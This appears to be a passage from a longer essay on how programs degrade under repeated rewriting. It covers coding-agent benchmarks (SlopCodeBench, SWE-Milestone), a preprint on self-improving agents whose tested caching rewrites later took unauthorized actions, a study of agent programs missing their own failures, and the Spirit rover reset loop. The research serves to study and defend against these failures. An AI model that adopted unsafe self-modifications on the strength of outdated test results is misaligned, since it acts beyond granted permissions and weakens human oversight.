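László Belady and Meir Lehman studied successive releases of OS/360, an operating system for IBM mainframes, and formulated laws of how large programs evolve. According to one, a program in use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. According to another, the changes make it more complex unless someone works to prevent this. Adding a special case to an existing function is usually quicker than reorganising it, but leaves the next programmer with more to understand.

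People also make more mistakes in code they don't understand. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of bug fixes from four large operating systems (Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system). At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, 39 percent were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the files involved made 27 percent of the incorrect fixes. Unfamiliarity probably contributed, but showing this would require knowing what share of the correct fixes such developers made.

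An incorrect fix may add a new fault or only leave part of the old one in place. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post, quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that roughly 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect, rising to over 20 percent in some very complex and badly structured programs. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes cases where the fix for one regression introduces the next.

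### A simple balance of faults

Let F(n) be the number of faults in a program after n rewrites. Suppose each rewrite removes a fraction r of the existing faults and adds b new ones:

F(n+1) = (1 - r) × F(n) + b

With r = 0.1 and b = 2, a program that starts with no faults has about 13 after ten rewrites and 17.6 after twenty, and the number settles at 20. At that level, each rewrite removes 2 faults and adds 2. If a program starts with 50 faults, the number gradually falls to the same level, which is always b divided by r.

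The number of faults settles at a higher level when some repairs add new ones. If one repair in five adds a new fault, each rewrite reduces the existing faults by 8 percent instead of 10, and the number settles at 25. If one repair in two does, which is Brooks's highest estimate, it settles at 40.

The result is different if b rises with the program's complexity. Suppose b starts at 2 and rises by 0.1 with each rewrite as the program becomes more complex. The program has about 29 faults after 20 rewrites and 110 after 100, when the total is growing by about one fault per rewrite. It keeps growing unless r rises too or someone simplifies the code, which is the exception in Belady and Lehman's law.

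The equation assumes that all faults are equally easy to remove. A latent fault causes no failures, so perhaps nobody looks for it, and its r may be close to zero. If r is zero, the number of faults grows by b with every rewrite, even if the code never becomes more complex.

### Five versions of a search tool

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.) The preprint first appeared in March 2026. Its revised version tests 15 models on 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints.

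At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the program it left at the previous one. Only the program's folder carries over, not the earlier conversation, so the agent must infer its past design decisions from the code. It never sees the tests. The specification describes the program's external behavior and includes examples, but the agent decides how to structure the code.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code:

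1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters.
2. It must also search JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It must find patterns in the structure of the code. For example, the pattern "$X == $X", where $X stands for any expression, should find every comparison of something with itself.
4. It must support rules that select particular kinds of code, and fix some matches automatically.
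5. It must also handle Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that writes its first version around Python has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If it keeps the code for each language separate, it can add a language without changing the rest. The third checkpoint requires a bigger change, because matching characters is not enough to find structure. In one solution, one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop.

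### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure this concentration of complexity, which they call structural erosion. They first give each function f a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of source code. CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, which is roughly one more than its number of decision points. Erosion is then the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10:

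erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. The agent then has to add ten decision points. If it adds them to the large function, which grows to 144 lines, that function's mass becomes 30 × 12 = 360 and erosion rises to 0.64. If it writes two new functions of 25 lines with five decision points each, erosion falls to 0.43.

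The second measure covers redundant code:

verbosity = lines that are flagged or duplicated / all lines

A program flags lines that match any of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

### What the agents achieved

No agent solved any problem from the first checkpoint to the last. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of checkpoints solved under three standards and the average erosion and verbosity of their code. "All tests" includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, and "core tests" cover only behaviour that the specification states or shows.

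| Model | All tests | New tests only | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 26.0 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 18.9 | 51.0 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 57.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 28.1 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

(The paper's text credits Opus 4.5 with the core score of 67.3 percent, but its tables give that score to Opus 4.6.)

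GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of those it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. Some of these failures are regressions. Others may be mistakes that the agent made at an earlier checkpoint and never fixed, since the older tests include some it had never passed.

Across the models, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start of the problems to 35.5 percent at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. This doesn't prove that the agents' earlier code caused these changes, because the later checkpoints may simply be harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test agents on the same late checkpoints starting from a clean program.

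The change in the code itself is clearer. Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In the forge problem, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python module to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a CC of 92. The agent had replaced the module with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

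### How human code compares

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Only 18 projects exceeded the agents' average verbosity.

The difference in how often the code got worse is less consistent. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the human projects, compared with 77 percent for the agents, while verbosity rose in 68 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for the agents. The paper also reports that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agent code. But each agent step adds a whole feature to a small, young program, while a step in the human projects is the interval between randomly sampled changes, often in a large, mature program. So the comparison of levels is more convincing than the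 comparison of speeds.

SlopCodeBench also tested three GPT models with two other sets of instructions. The first told the agent to avoid bad habits such as giant functions, deep nesting and needless checks, and the second told it to plan before writing code. With the first set, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Only GPT 5.4 with the first set produced code that improved between start and end.

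A better start still helps. If erosion rose by 1.3 points per checkpoint, GPT 5.5 would take about 21 checkpoints to lose its 28-point gain, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. In a system that rewrites itself hundreds of times, the advantage could disappear.

### Does untidy code contain more faults?

Erosion and verbosity are not counts of faults, since a long, repetitive function can work perfectly. If erosion made later faults more likely, as b does when it rises with complexity, programs with more erosion should do worse at the next checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with a correlation of -0.018 between erosion and the next pass rate. Changing the complexity threshold or the formula for mass made little difference. The number of lines was a better predictor but still a weak one, with a correlation of -0.212.

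The new instructions are a more direct test because they were written to change the code. GPT 5.5's code became much tidier, but the number of checkpoints at which it passed all tests fell from 29 to 18. The instructions may have done harm in another way, such as by distracting the agent from the specification. Still, if untidiness were the main cause of failure over these few checkpoints, we would expect the tidier code to pass all tests at more of them.

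The next checkpoint did tend to cost more when the code was more eroded (a correlation of 0.167) or longer (0.502). A longer program takes more reading before an agent can change it. SlopCodeBench therefore supports Belady and Lehman's law about complexity better than it supports the idea that b keeps rising. Its programs may also be too short-lived for the harm to appear.

### The same tasks with clean code

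A second preprint, *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison with clean code. It rebuilds parts of the history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of changes with one purpose. In the continuous setting, an agent works through a project's milestones in an order that respects their dependencies, keeping its own changes in place. In the independent setting, it attempts each milestone on the code as the human developers left it.

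Their score counts both new features and regressions. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it stays low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that already pass and must keep passing. An agent that fixes 15 of the 17 and breaks 30 others has a recall of 0.88, a precision of 0.35 and a score of about 0.50. Those 30 are less than half a percent of the tests that were passing, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the software has stopped working.

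Models scored over 80 percent in the independent setting, but the best continuous score, by Claude Opus 4.6, was 38.03 percent. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent. The milestones were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. Part of the drop could come from the long session, in which the agent's software repeatedly shortens the record of earlier work. But agents in SlopCodeBench started every checkpoint with a fresh session and still did worse as they went on, so session length probably doesn't explain all of it.

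For Claude Opus 4.6, Deng and colleagues also traced every test that went from passing to failing until the agent repaired the fault or the run ended. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share in later ones, as did tests that could no longer run at all. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate but didn't repair old damage fast enough. In the balance equation, this points to a low r at least as much as to a rising b.

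The best scores tended to come from agents that tested their work moderately often, and the worst came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files and rarely ran the tests. This is only a correlation, and an agent may edit a file repeatedly because it is already doing badly.

### Newer models

Neither paper covers the newest models, but several are listed on *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, passing all tests at 32 of the 196 checkpoints (16.33 percent), three more than GPT 5.5. Astra did this at extra-high effort; at medium effort it solved 29, the same number as GPT 5.5 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 73.98 percent on the core tests but no more than 14.29 percent on all tests. Newer models have improved more at the main features than at getting every detail right and keeping it right.

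The leaderboard is less useful for judging code quality. Two of Snorkel AI's figures for Astra at extra-high effort contradict each other. The page lists a verbosity of 0.158, which would be below the human average of 0.19, but it also lists 83 percent of the lines in Astra's code as flagged, and by its definition verbosity can't be lower than the flagged share. The page also gives only averages for whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

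### From editing a product to editing oneself

In both benchmarks, the agents edited a product, not themselves. The model and its harness stayed the same throughout, however bad the product became. But a harness is also a program, so an agent that repeatedly extends its own harness could well produce the same long functions and unrepaired regressions. How much this would matter depends on what else the system does. Agents in SlopCodeBench didn't have to pass hidden tests before moving on, and they had no archive to return to. The closest parallel is the DGM run without an archive, which barely improved on its initial agent.

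Self-modification could also make the decline faster. In the benchmarks, a fault in the search tool makes that tool worse but doesn't affect the agent. If the search tool is part of the agent's own harness, the agent may miss relevant code during its next rewrite, repair fewer old faults and add more new ones. Both r and b would then depend on the code that the agent is rewriting, so a good rewrite could also improve them. Neither benchmark can measure either effect.

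## A cached permission: how a tested rewrite became unsafe

The agents in SlopCodeBench damaged their programs by editing them. A rewrite can also pass every test, do no harm for a while, and then become unsafe because something outside the program changes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, an October 2026 preprint, Zhang, Wang and colleagues deliberately created this situation and recorded which version ran at every step. They are a different group from the one that built the Darwin Gödel Machine. Nobody has replicated their work.

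Suppose an agent acts for a user using a token, a piece of data that entitles its holder to take certain actions. Before every action, the founder checks with the service whether the token still permits it. In the experiments, this check takes 12 units and the action takes 1. The program can also look up the token's version number, which changes whenever someone changes the token's permissions. This lookup takes 1 unit.

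A rewrite can therefore cache the answer (store it for reuse) and check again only when the version number has changed. For ten requests with an unchanged token, the founder and the cached version give the same answers, but the founder uses 130 units and the cached version uses 32.

The service then introduces delegation, which lets a token get its permission from an upstream grant. If someone revokes that grant, the token becomes invalid but its version number stays the same. The cached version finds the number unchanged, reuses the old answer and acts without permission. The founder queries the service and stops because the token is invalid.

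The cache depended on permission never changing unless the version number did, which was true when the tests ran. This is a latent fault like the division in the greenhouse program, except that a change to the service, rather than another rewrite, exposed it.

### How the experiments worked

In each run, a fixed language model, the editor, repeatedly rewrites a small Python program. In the main experiments, it proposes two rewrites per round, and validation compares them with the current version. Some instructions call for a more efficient program and others for clearer code, but all require the program to follow the authorization rules.

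The main tasks came in four families:

- session authorization, where a program may read data only while the session has permission
- filesystem containment, where it may write only inside one folder, even if a link leads elsewhere
- tool approval, where a token allows a limited number of uses up to a certain amount and date
- user consent, where a simulated user agrees to an action or refuses it

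Each test is a stream of requests mixed with other events, such as someone revoking a permission. Validation used up to 24 streams, rollback used another 24, and 24 hidden streams measured the outcome. The test environment kept its own record of every protected action, including any that a program left out of its output. Zhang and colleagues call a program safe if it takes no unauthorized action, and fully correct if it also completes all permitted work, so a program that refuses every request is safe but not fully correct.

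### What the change exposed

In the delegation experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder each produced 24 histories (sequences of versions). For four rounds, every rewrite had to pass all the tests. Zhang and colleagues then made permission depend on either an upstream grant or a resource's classification, which can rise above what a token allows. Neither dependency had appeared in any earlier test.

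Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced by then, 22 were unsafe under the new rules. All the founders were still fully correct. Sonnet's programs tended to miss permitted work instead, and Qwen's remained correct. GPT may have done worst because it cut costs the most, and a program that makes fewer checks depends more on the assumptions that replaced them. In separate runs on user consent, GPT's programs saved about 76 percent of the founder's cost, while Qwen's correct programs saved about 25 percent.

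The fault was easy to repair. When the system kept editing the incumbent and tested every candidate under the new rules, it selected no unsafe program in the next six rounds. But when it chose from an archive by stored test results, it selected an unsafe program in all six rounds of all 22 histories. In 123 of those 132 selections, a new proposal that passed the current tests was available.

The archive supplies both the version to run and the version to edit. Retesting only the version to edit left all 22 histories unsafe. Retesting only the version to run made all 72 histories fully correct on the main tests, even though some edits still started from unsafe code.

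Going back to the last version that had passed everything would not have been reliable either. Zhang and colleagues looked up the most recent such version in each history and ran it under the new rules. Of the 72 programs, 20 were unsafe and 15 failed in some other way.

### Old scores in an archive

To see whether existing self-improvement software would make the same mistake, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenEvolve, an open-source system that improves programs by repeated editing and selection, and the DGM's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. They supplied the authorization tests and the rule for choosing which program to run. GPT and Sonnet produced 48 histories, and the new dependency appeared after eight rounds.

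Stored scores kept 22 of the 48 histories unsafe up to round 100. All 22 were among GPT's 24 histories, and every affected archive contained a correct program. In one DGM history, the program from round 3 scored 0.108 under the old tests and would have scored zero under the new ones. The archive already held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13, but the system kept choosing the one from round 3.

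In a parallel set of runs, Zhang and colleagues retested every archived program at round 20, replaced the old scores and continued to round 60. The history above switched to the program from round 13 before the editor had written anything new. All 48 histories ended with programs that were fully correct on the main tests. On independent tests, which combined events in new ways, 3 of these final programs were unsafe and 43 were fully correct. In the runs that kept the old scores, 25 were unsafe and 6 were fully correct.

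One of the three remaining faults was a caching error that tests could easily miss. The program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for the token. Suppose the user's permissions change, giving the token a new version number, and request A arrives. The program sees that the number has changed, checks A again and stores the new number. When request B arrives, the number matches, so the program reuses its old decision about B, made under the previous permissions. The main tests never included events in this order.

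Current tests also can't prevent an editor from adding new faults. In one GPT history that always used current tests, the chosen program was correct at round 20, unsafe at round 63, correct at round 68 and unsafe again at round 93, according to the independent tests. These were four different programs, so the unsafe program at round 93 was not the one from round 63 restored from the archive.

A routine update can make a test result obsolete. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that the same patch can behave differently after an update to software it depends on. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each test result was based on, and testing again when a relevant dependency changes. A second survey with the same main title, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, recommends adopting a version only if it does better on a fixed set of held-out tests, breaks nothing on protected tests and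 can be rolled back safely. These are sensible conditions for adoption, but the cached permission could have met all three when the system adopted it and still become unsafe later.

### When every proposal fails

A known failure can also persist without an archive or any change in the rules. Suppose validation shows that the incumbent is unsafe, and both proposals fail too. Many loops keep the incumbent when they reject a proposal, which is reasonable if the incumbent works, but here the system would keep running a program that has just failed its tests.

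Zhang and colleagues compared four rules for this situation:

| Rule | What runs next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The failed incumbent | The known failure continues |
| Return to the founder | The first version | The founder may fail under new rules |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests | There may be no such version |
| Pause | Nothing | Permitted work stops too |

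To compare the first two rules, the researchers gave GPT and Sonnet the same 42 unsafe programs. All of GPT's proposals failed for 6 of the programs, and all of Sonnet's failed for 8. Keeping the incumbent left all 14 cases unsafe, while returning to the founder made them all safe. The incumbent, proposals and test results were the same under both rules, so the difference came entirely from the choice of rule.

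Longer runs suggest that the problem depends heavily on the editor. Across 198 histories from 36 starting programs, an unsafe program remained in use in 346 rounds after full validation began. In each of these rounds, the code was unchanged from the round before because both proposals had failed. Qwen was the editor in 345 of the 346 rounds.

The unsafe programs had entered these histories during the first three rounds, when validation used only 12 of the 24 streams. A fallback matters when earlier tests were too weak or the rules have since changed. If full validation starts with a correct founder and the rules stay the same, the incumbent always passes, so the system needs no fallback.

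Restoring the founder doesn't help if the new rules make it unsafe too. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a requirement that every earlier program failed, including the founder. A system that paused when nothing passed took no unauthorized action while the editor looked for a repair. The editor found one in the first round in 23 of 24 histories, and in the other it needed two rounds. Keeping the incumbent therefore caused only one unsafe round. Pausing can do harm in some systems, though. If a greenhouse program pauses for a week, the plants may die. Validated rollback avoids some of these interruptions because it pauses only if no earlier version passes. However, it restores only the program's code and may leave stored data in place.

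### Which version should the editor revise?

The editor can start again from the founder while a different program stays in use. To see whether this helps, Zhang and colleagues took 42 unsafe programs produced by three weaker editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) and gave each one back to the model that had produced it. After six rounds, 14 histories were still unsafe when the model edited the failed program, compared with only 1 when it edited the founder.

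Most of the difference came from Qwen. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all of the same 42 programs from either starting point. Starting from the founder probably helped because it still contains the check that the failed program lacks. An editor starting from the founder only has to keep the check, while one starting from the failed program has to work out what is missing.

In one consent task, the user approves two requests to publish something and then withdraws consent before two more. The failed program carries out all four, because the stored consent still has the right scope and hasn't expired. The repair adds the condition that the stored consent must come from the current state of the service. The repaired program carries out the first two requests and refuses the other two. It uses 50 units of work for the four requests, up from 16, because it has to check every time.

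Even GPT needed time to make repairs. The program in use was correct in 245 of 252 rounds when GPT edited the failed programs and kept the incumbent after a rejection, and in all 252 with a return to the founder after each rejection.

### How much of the saving survived

The largest experiment tested whether rewriting still has any benefit under safety controls. It followed 288 correct founders for 12 rounds under each set of controls, with the same three weaker editors. The runs in the first two rows of the table used half the validation tests for the first three rounds and all of them afterwards. Savings are relative to the founder.

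| Controls | Unsafe at the end, consent tasks (of 72) | Fully correct at the end (of 288) | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent | 48 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 7 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full validation from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

Faults still appeared when the editor revised the founder instead of the incumbent. On the consent tasks, 63 of 72 histories were unsafe at some point with the founder and 61 with the incumbent, but far more of the unsafe histories recovered with the founder.

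These faults also occurred without instructions to cut costs. When the editor was told to write clear code and not to optimise cost, 30 of the 72 consent histories ended unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also tried a guard that blocks unauthorized actions as they happen. With it, none of the 288 programs ended unsafe, but only 253 were fully correct, since a guard can't make a program resume permitted work that it has stopped doing.

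The 43 percent saving does not include the work of validation. If each version handles only one batch before the next rewrite, validation takes more work than the rewrites save. At 100 batches per version, the total work over the 12 rounds was about 35 percent below the founder's with validated rollback and 37 percent below with full validation.

Half of the founders also made redundant checks, so some of the saving came from removing checks that a careful programmer might not have written. In the archive experiments, the median saving was 47.9 percent compared with a founder that made redundant checks, but only 16.6 percent compared with a program that checks once per request.

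Zhang and colleagues wrote the tasks and chose dependencies that a local cache would miss, so 22 out of 24 is not an estimate of how often this happens in real software. They also assumed a correct founder, correct rules and tests that judge correctly. In their separate study of airline and retail customer-service dialogues, the number of unauthorized actions that agents proposed went from 63 out of 672 before rewriting to 57 out of 672 after, so rewriting did not noticeably make this worse.

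### Does a program notice that it has failed?

In the delegation experiment, the new rules arrived together with new tests. In normal use, a service might change without notice, and these fallbacks can help only after something detects the failure. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, preprint, November 2026) measured how often the programs that agents write detect their own failures.

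The agents wrote programs for five domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service that needs more or fewer servers as traffic changes, and AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from several applications. The agents improved the programs by running them and revising the code. The final programs then ran without the agents.

Some program formats required the agent to state the assumptions behind its rules and write a check for each one. A check that failed often enough raised an alarm. During improvement, however, the system chose which versions to keep by task score alone, so better checks gave a version no advantage.

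Cao and colleagues then changed the environment in ways the agents had not seen. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original score over ten runs, and a miss when its checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of those runs. The table covers programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program achieves less than half of its usual successes, and the general monitor raises one when recorded statistics leave their normal range.

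| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In Seaquest, for instance, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. One program checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. Then a change made divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never touched a diver again, and rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero. There was no alarm because the check never ran.

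The general monitor's serious drawback is that it also reacts to harmless changes. In Seaquest it raised an alarm in 69 percent of the cases where the program still worked, compared with 11 percent for the outcome rule. In Craftax it was useless, because it raised alarms on 68 percent of days when nothing had changed.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the full set of Seaquest programs, which includes programs without checks. When Cao and colleagues pooled all the standard programs with checks and allowed for the small number of changes, the 95 percent interval for the share of failures missed ran from 40 to 83 percent in Seaquest and from 8 to 100 percent in Kangaroo. Only AppWorld's interval was entirely above 50 percent. They had chosen the AppWorld definition of failure after two earlier ones gave too few cases, but they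 committed to it before testing 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95 percent of failures. Nobody outside the group has repeated the study.

The agents could repair most of these failures when asked. Without being told what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks. Two weaker models rarely repaired the failures in the online service, so an alarm would have helped them less.

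To estimate how much is lost when a program fails without alerting the agent, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day runs in which the environment changed before day 4 and the agent could make one repair. In the failing Seaquest runs, programs reached 35 percent of their normal total if nothing called the agent, 46 percent if their own checks called it, and 86 percent if the call came on the day of the change. A perfect repairer that relied on the programs' own checks would have added only one percentage point.

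Much of the problem lay in the instructions, which, outside AppWorld, had not mentioned that an alarm would call the agent back. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the checks were the only way to get a repair. With new Codex programs, the share of failures missed then fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 percent to zero in AppWorld. They had predicted that Codex would keep missing many failures, and they list this as one of 36 failed predictions out of 120. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed between 84 and 100 percent of failures in AppWorld.

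In Seaquest, the improvement came from a new check that rescues kept happening within a certain time. A similar check would not catch the cached permission, because the program keeps completing requests, including ones it should refuse. The new AppWorld checks are more relevant. A program there has no direct way to verify its report, so Codex had it fetch the same information in two ways and compare the answers. The cached version could similarly query the service about a few requests that its cache would allow, and raise an alarm if the service refused one. That would lose part of the saving from caching, and any unauthorized action between two such checks would still go through.

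## The Spirit rover and agents with memory: what a restart clears

Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't fix a fault caused by data that every version loads. In January 2004 the computer on NASA's Mars rover Spirit kept restarting, alternating between two copies of its software, because both copies read the same stored files. Reeves, who had led the team that wrote the rover's software, and Neilson, a fellow engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, describe the failure in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

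People wrote every version of Spirit's software, so the rover was not a self-modifying AI. Its files held images and measurements, not lessons for its own use. The same mechanism applies to an AI agent with memory because the agent also loads stored data when it starts, and those data affect what it does next.

### How old files used up the memory

*Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*, in the Los Angeles Times, explained that Spirit had 256 megabytes of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and 128 megabytes of working memory, which doesn't. The rover saved its files in flash. Whenever the rover started, a commercial software library read all the folders in flash and built a map of them in working memory.

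When the rover deleted a file, it freed space in flash but not in working memory, because the library only marked the entry as deleted and the map still reserved room for it. A folder that had shrunk from 1,000 files to 10 took up as much of the map as before.

Two wrong settings made this dangerous. The first let the map, which started with 256 kilobytes, take another 256 whenever it ran out, without limit. Only about 4 megabytes were free, enough for some sixteen such steps. The second made the system silently suspend any task that asked for a new file when no memory was left, when it should have refused to create the file.

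NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, attributes the anomaly to incorrect settings. Reeves and Neilson call the library's design the root cause and say the settings made its effects worse. They add that a fixed limit on the map would have prevented the memory from running out.

### A reset that led back to the fault

On 21 January, Spirit's eighteenth Martian day, a routine test of a mirror motor created many new files. Working memory ran out, and the system suspended the task that was saving the files. Another program, which checked for suspended tasks, then reset the computer, as designed.

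A reset fixes many faults because it empties working memory. But each time Spirit's software started, it read the flash folders again and rebuilt the map, which filled the memory again. The next attempt to create a file failed, and another reset followed. By the next day the rover was probably in a continuous loop of resets. The software delayed the first two resets by 15 minutes each and the third by an hour, then repeated the pattern, to give engineers time to send commands.

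The suspended task also held a lock on the file system. The shutdown procedure waited for this lock with no time limit, so Spirit could not switch itself off for the night. On the twentieth day the engineers commanded a shutdown. Fifty minutes later they checked by requesting a short radio signal, and the rover sent one, which showed it was still on. It stayed on because the procedure was stuck, not because it had any aim of doing so. The batteries drained overnight until a protective circuit in the charger cut the power.

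The engineers regained control with a command for "crippled mode", an idea from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. Hardware alone processes the command, so it works even when the software is stuck. The command sets a bit that makes the software skip the flash file system at its next start. Spirit's software then created a small, empty file system in working memory under the same name. With almost nothing to map, the software started normally, and the next shutdown command worked.

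However, turning the power off cleared the bit but kept the files that caused the fault. The rover shut down every night, so the engineers had to send the command again every morning.

On the twenty-seventh day, engineers deleted many old files and their folders, and Spirit started normally with its flash memory in use. The files were left over from the software the rover had carried at launch, which engineers had since replaced. The repeated failures had corrupted some of the other data, so the team later erased the flash memory in small pieces, checking both copies of the software after each piece, and rebuilt the file system.

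The fault appeared before the landing, when data from one rehearsal showed free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed the data in time. The test rovers also held fewer files than Spirit did. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything except a rehearsal of more than 11 Martian days would have triggered the failure, and the schedule had no room for one.

In April 2004 the team sent new software that removed deleted entries before building the map, limited how long a shutdown could wait, and entered crippled mode automatically after several resets. They considered the fixed limit on the map the correct design, but left it out because it might have exposed other behaviour that nobody had explored. Testing for that would have delayed the update. Instead, operators had to stop the rover's activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

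### When restarting on purpose helps

Many programs work better after a restart. A program that runs for weeks may slow down or fail because small errors build up, for example if it keeps reserving memory and never releases it. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping such a program in an orderly way before it fails and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. The restart clears the accumulated errors but does not fix the fault in the code.

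Their model has four states: robust, likely to fail, failed, and rejuvenating. A program starts in the robust state and becomes likely to fail as it ages. Then either it fails and needs repair, or the operator restarts it first. Either a repair or a planned restart returns it to the robust state.

Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, used a more general version of this model to work out when a planned restart pays. If restarts and repairs take so little time that it can be ignored, their cost formula becomes:

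cost per day = (K × F + k × (1 - F)) / (a + m)

*K* is the cost of a failure, and *k* is the cost of a planned restart. The average number of days the program stays robust is *a*. *F* is the chance that it fails before the planned restart, and *m* is the average number of days it runs in the aged state.

Suppose a, the number of days before the program ages, is 10, a failure costs 1,000 dollars and a planned restart costs 100. Once it has aged, the program is equally likely to fail on any day and lasts another five days on average. Without planned restarts, failures cost 1,000/15, or about 67 dollars a day. Restarting the program as soon as it has aged costs 100/10, or 10 dollars a day.

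Waiting a few days costs more than 10 dollars a day, because the program might fail in the meantime. Dohi and colleagues prove that when the risk of failure is constant, the best plan is either to restart at once or never to restart. If a planned restart cost 800 dollars, for instance, never planning one would be cheaper. Waiting can save money if the risk rises with time. If the aged program never fails in its first four days, a restart on the fourth day costs 100/14, or about 7 dollars a day.

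These results depend on the restart making the program as good as new. Spirit's resets didn't, because each one returned the rover to a state in which the next new file would cause a failure. In the formula, a was zero. Resetting the rover more often would only have produced more failures. Dohi and colleagues doubt that a repair renews a program, so they also analyse a model with a cleaning restart after every repair, but its results still depend on that restart working.

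An orderly shutdown relies on software that may already be failing. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed programs that can stop only by crashing and start only by recovering from a crash. The recovery code then runs at every start, so its faults are more likely to show up early. On Spirit, the orderly shutdown got stuck, whereas cutting the power worked. But the rover's corrupted files also show that a crash-only program needs storage that stays consistent even if the program stops halfway through a write.

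A crash need not stop the whole system. *Microreboot* reports that, in an experiment with an Internet auction site, restarting individual components fixed most of the failures that a full restart fixed. Restarting components was about ten times faster and lost about a tenth as much work.

### Changing a program while it runs

Since restarts interrupt service, engineers have also developed ways to replace code in a running program. The new code has to take over data the old code produced.

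Suppose the greenhouse program stores moisture as a percentage, and a new version stores it as a fraction and opens the valve below 0.3. The update must convert a stored reading of 20 to 0.2. If it doesn't, the new code compares 20 with 0.3 and keeps the valve shut even though the greenhouse is dry. New readings soon replace the old ones unless a sensor has stopped responding, because the original program keeps using that sensor's last reading.

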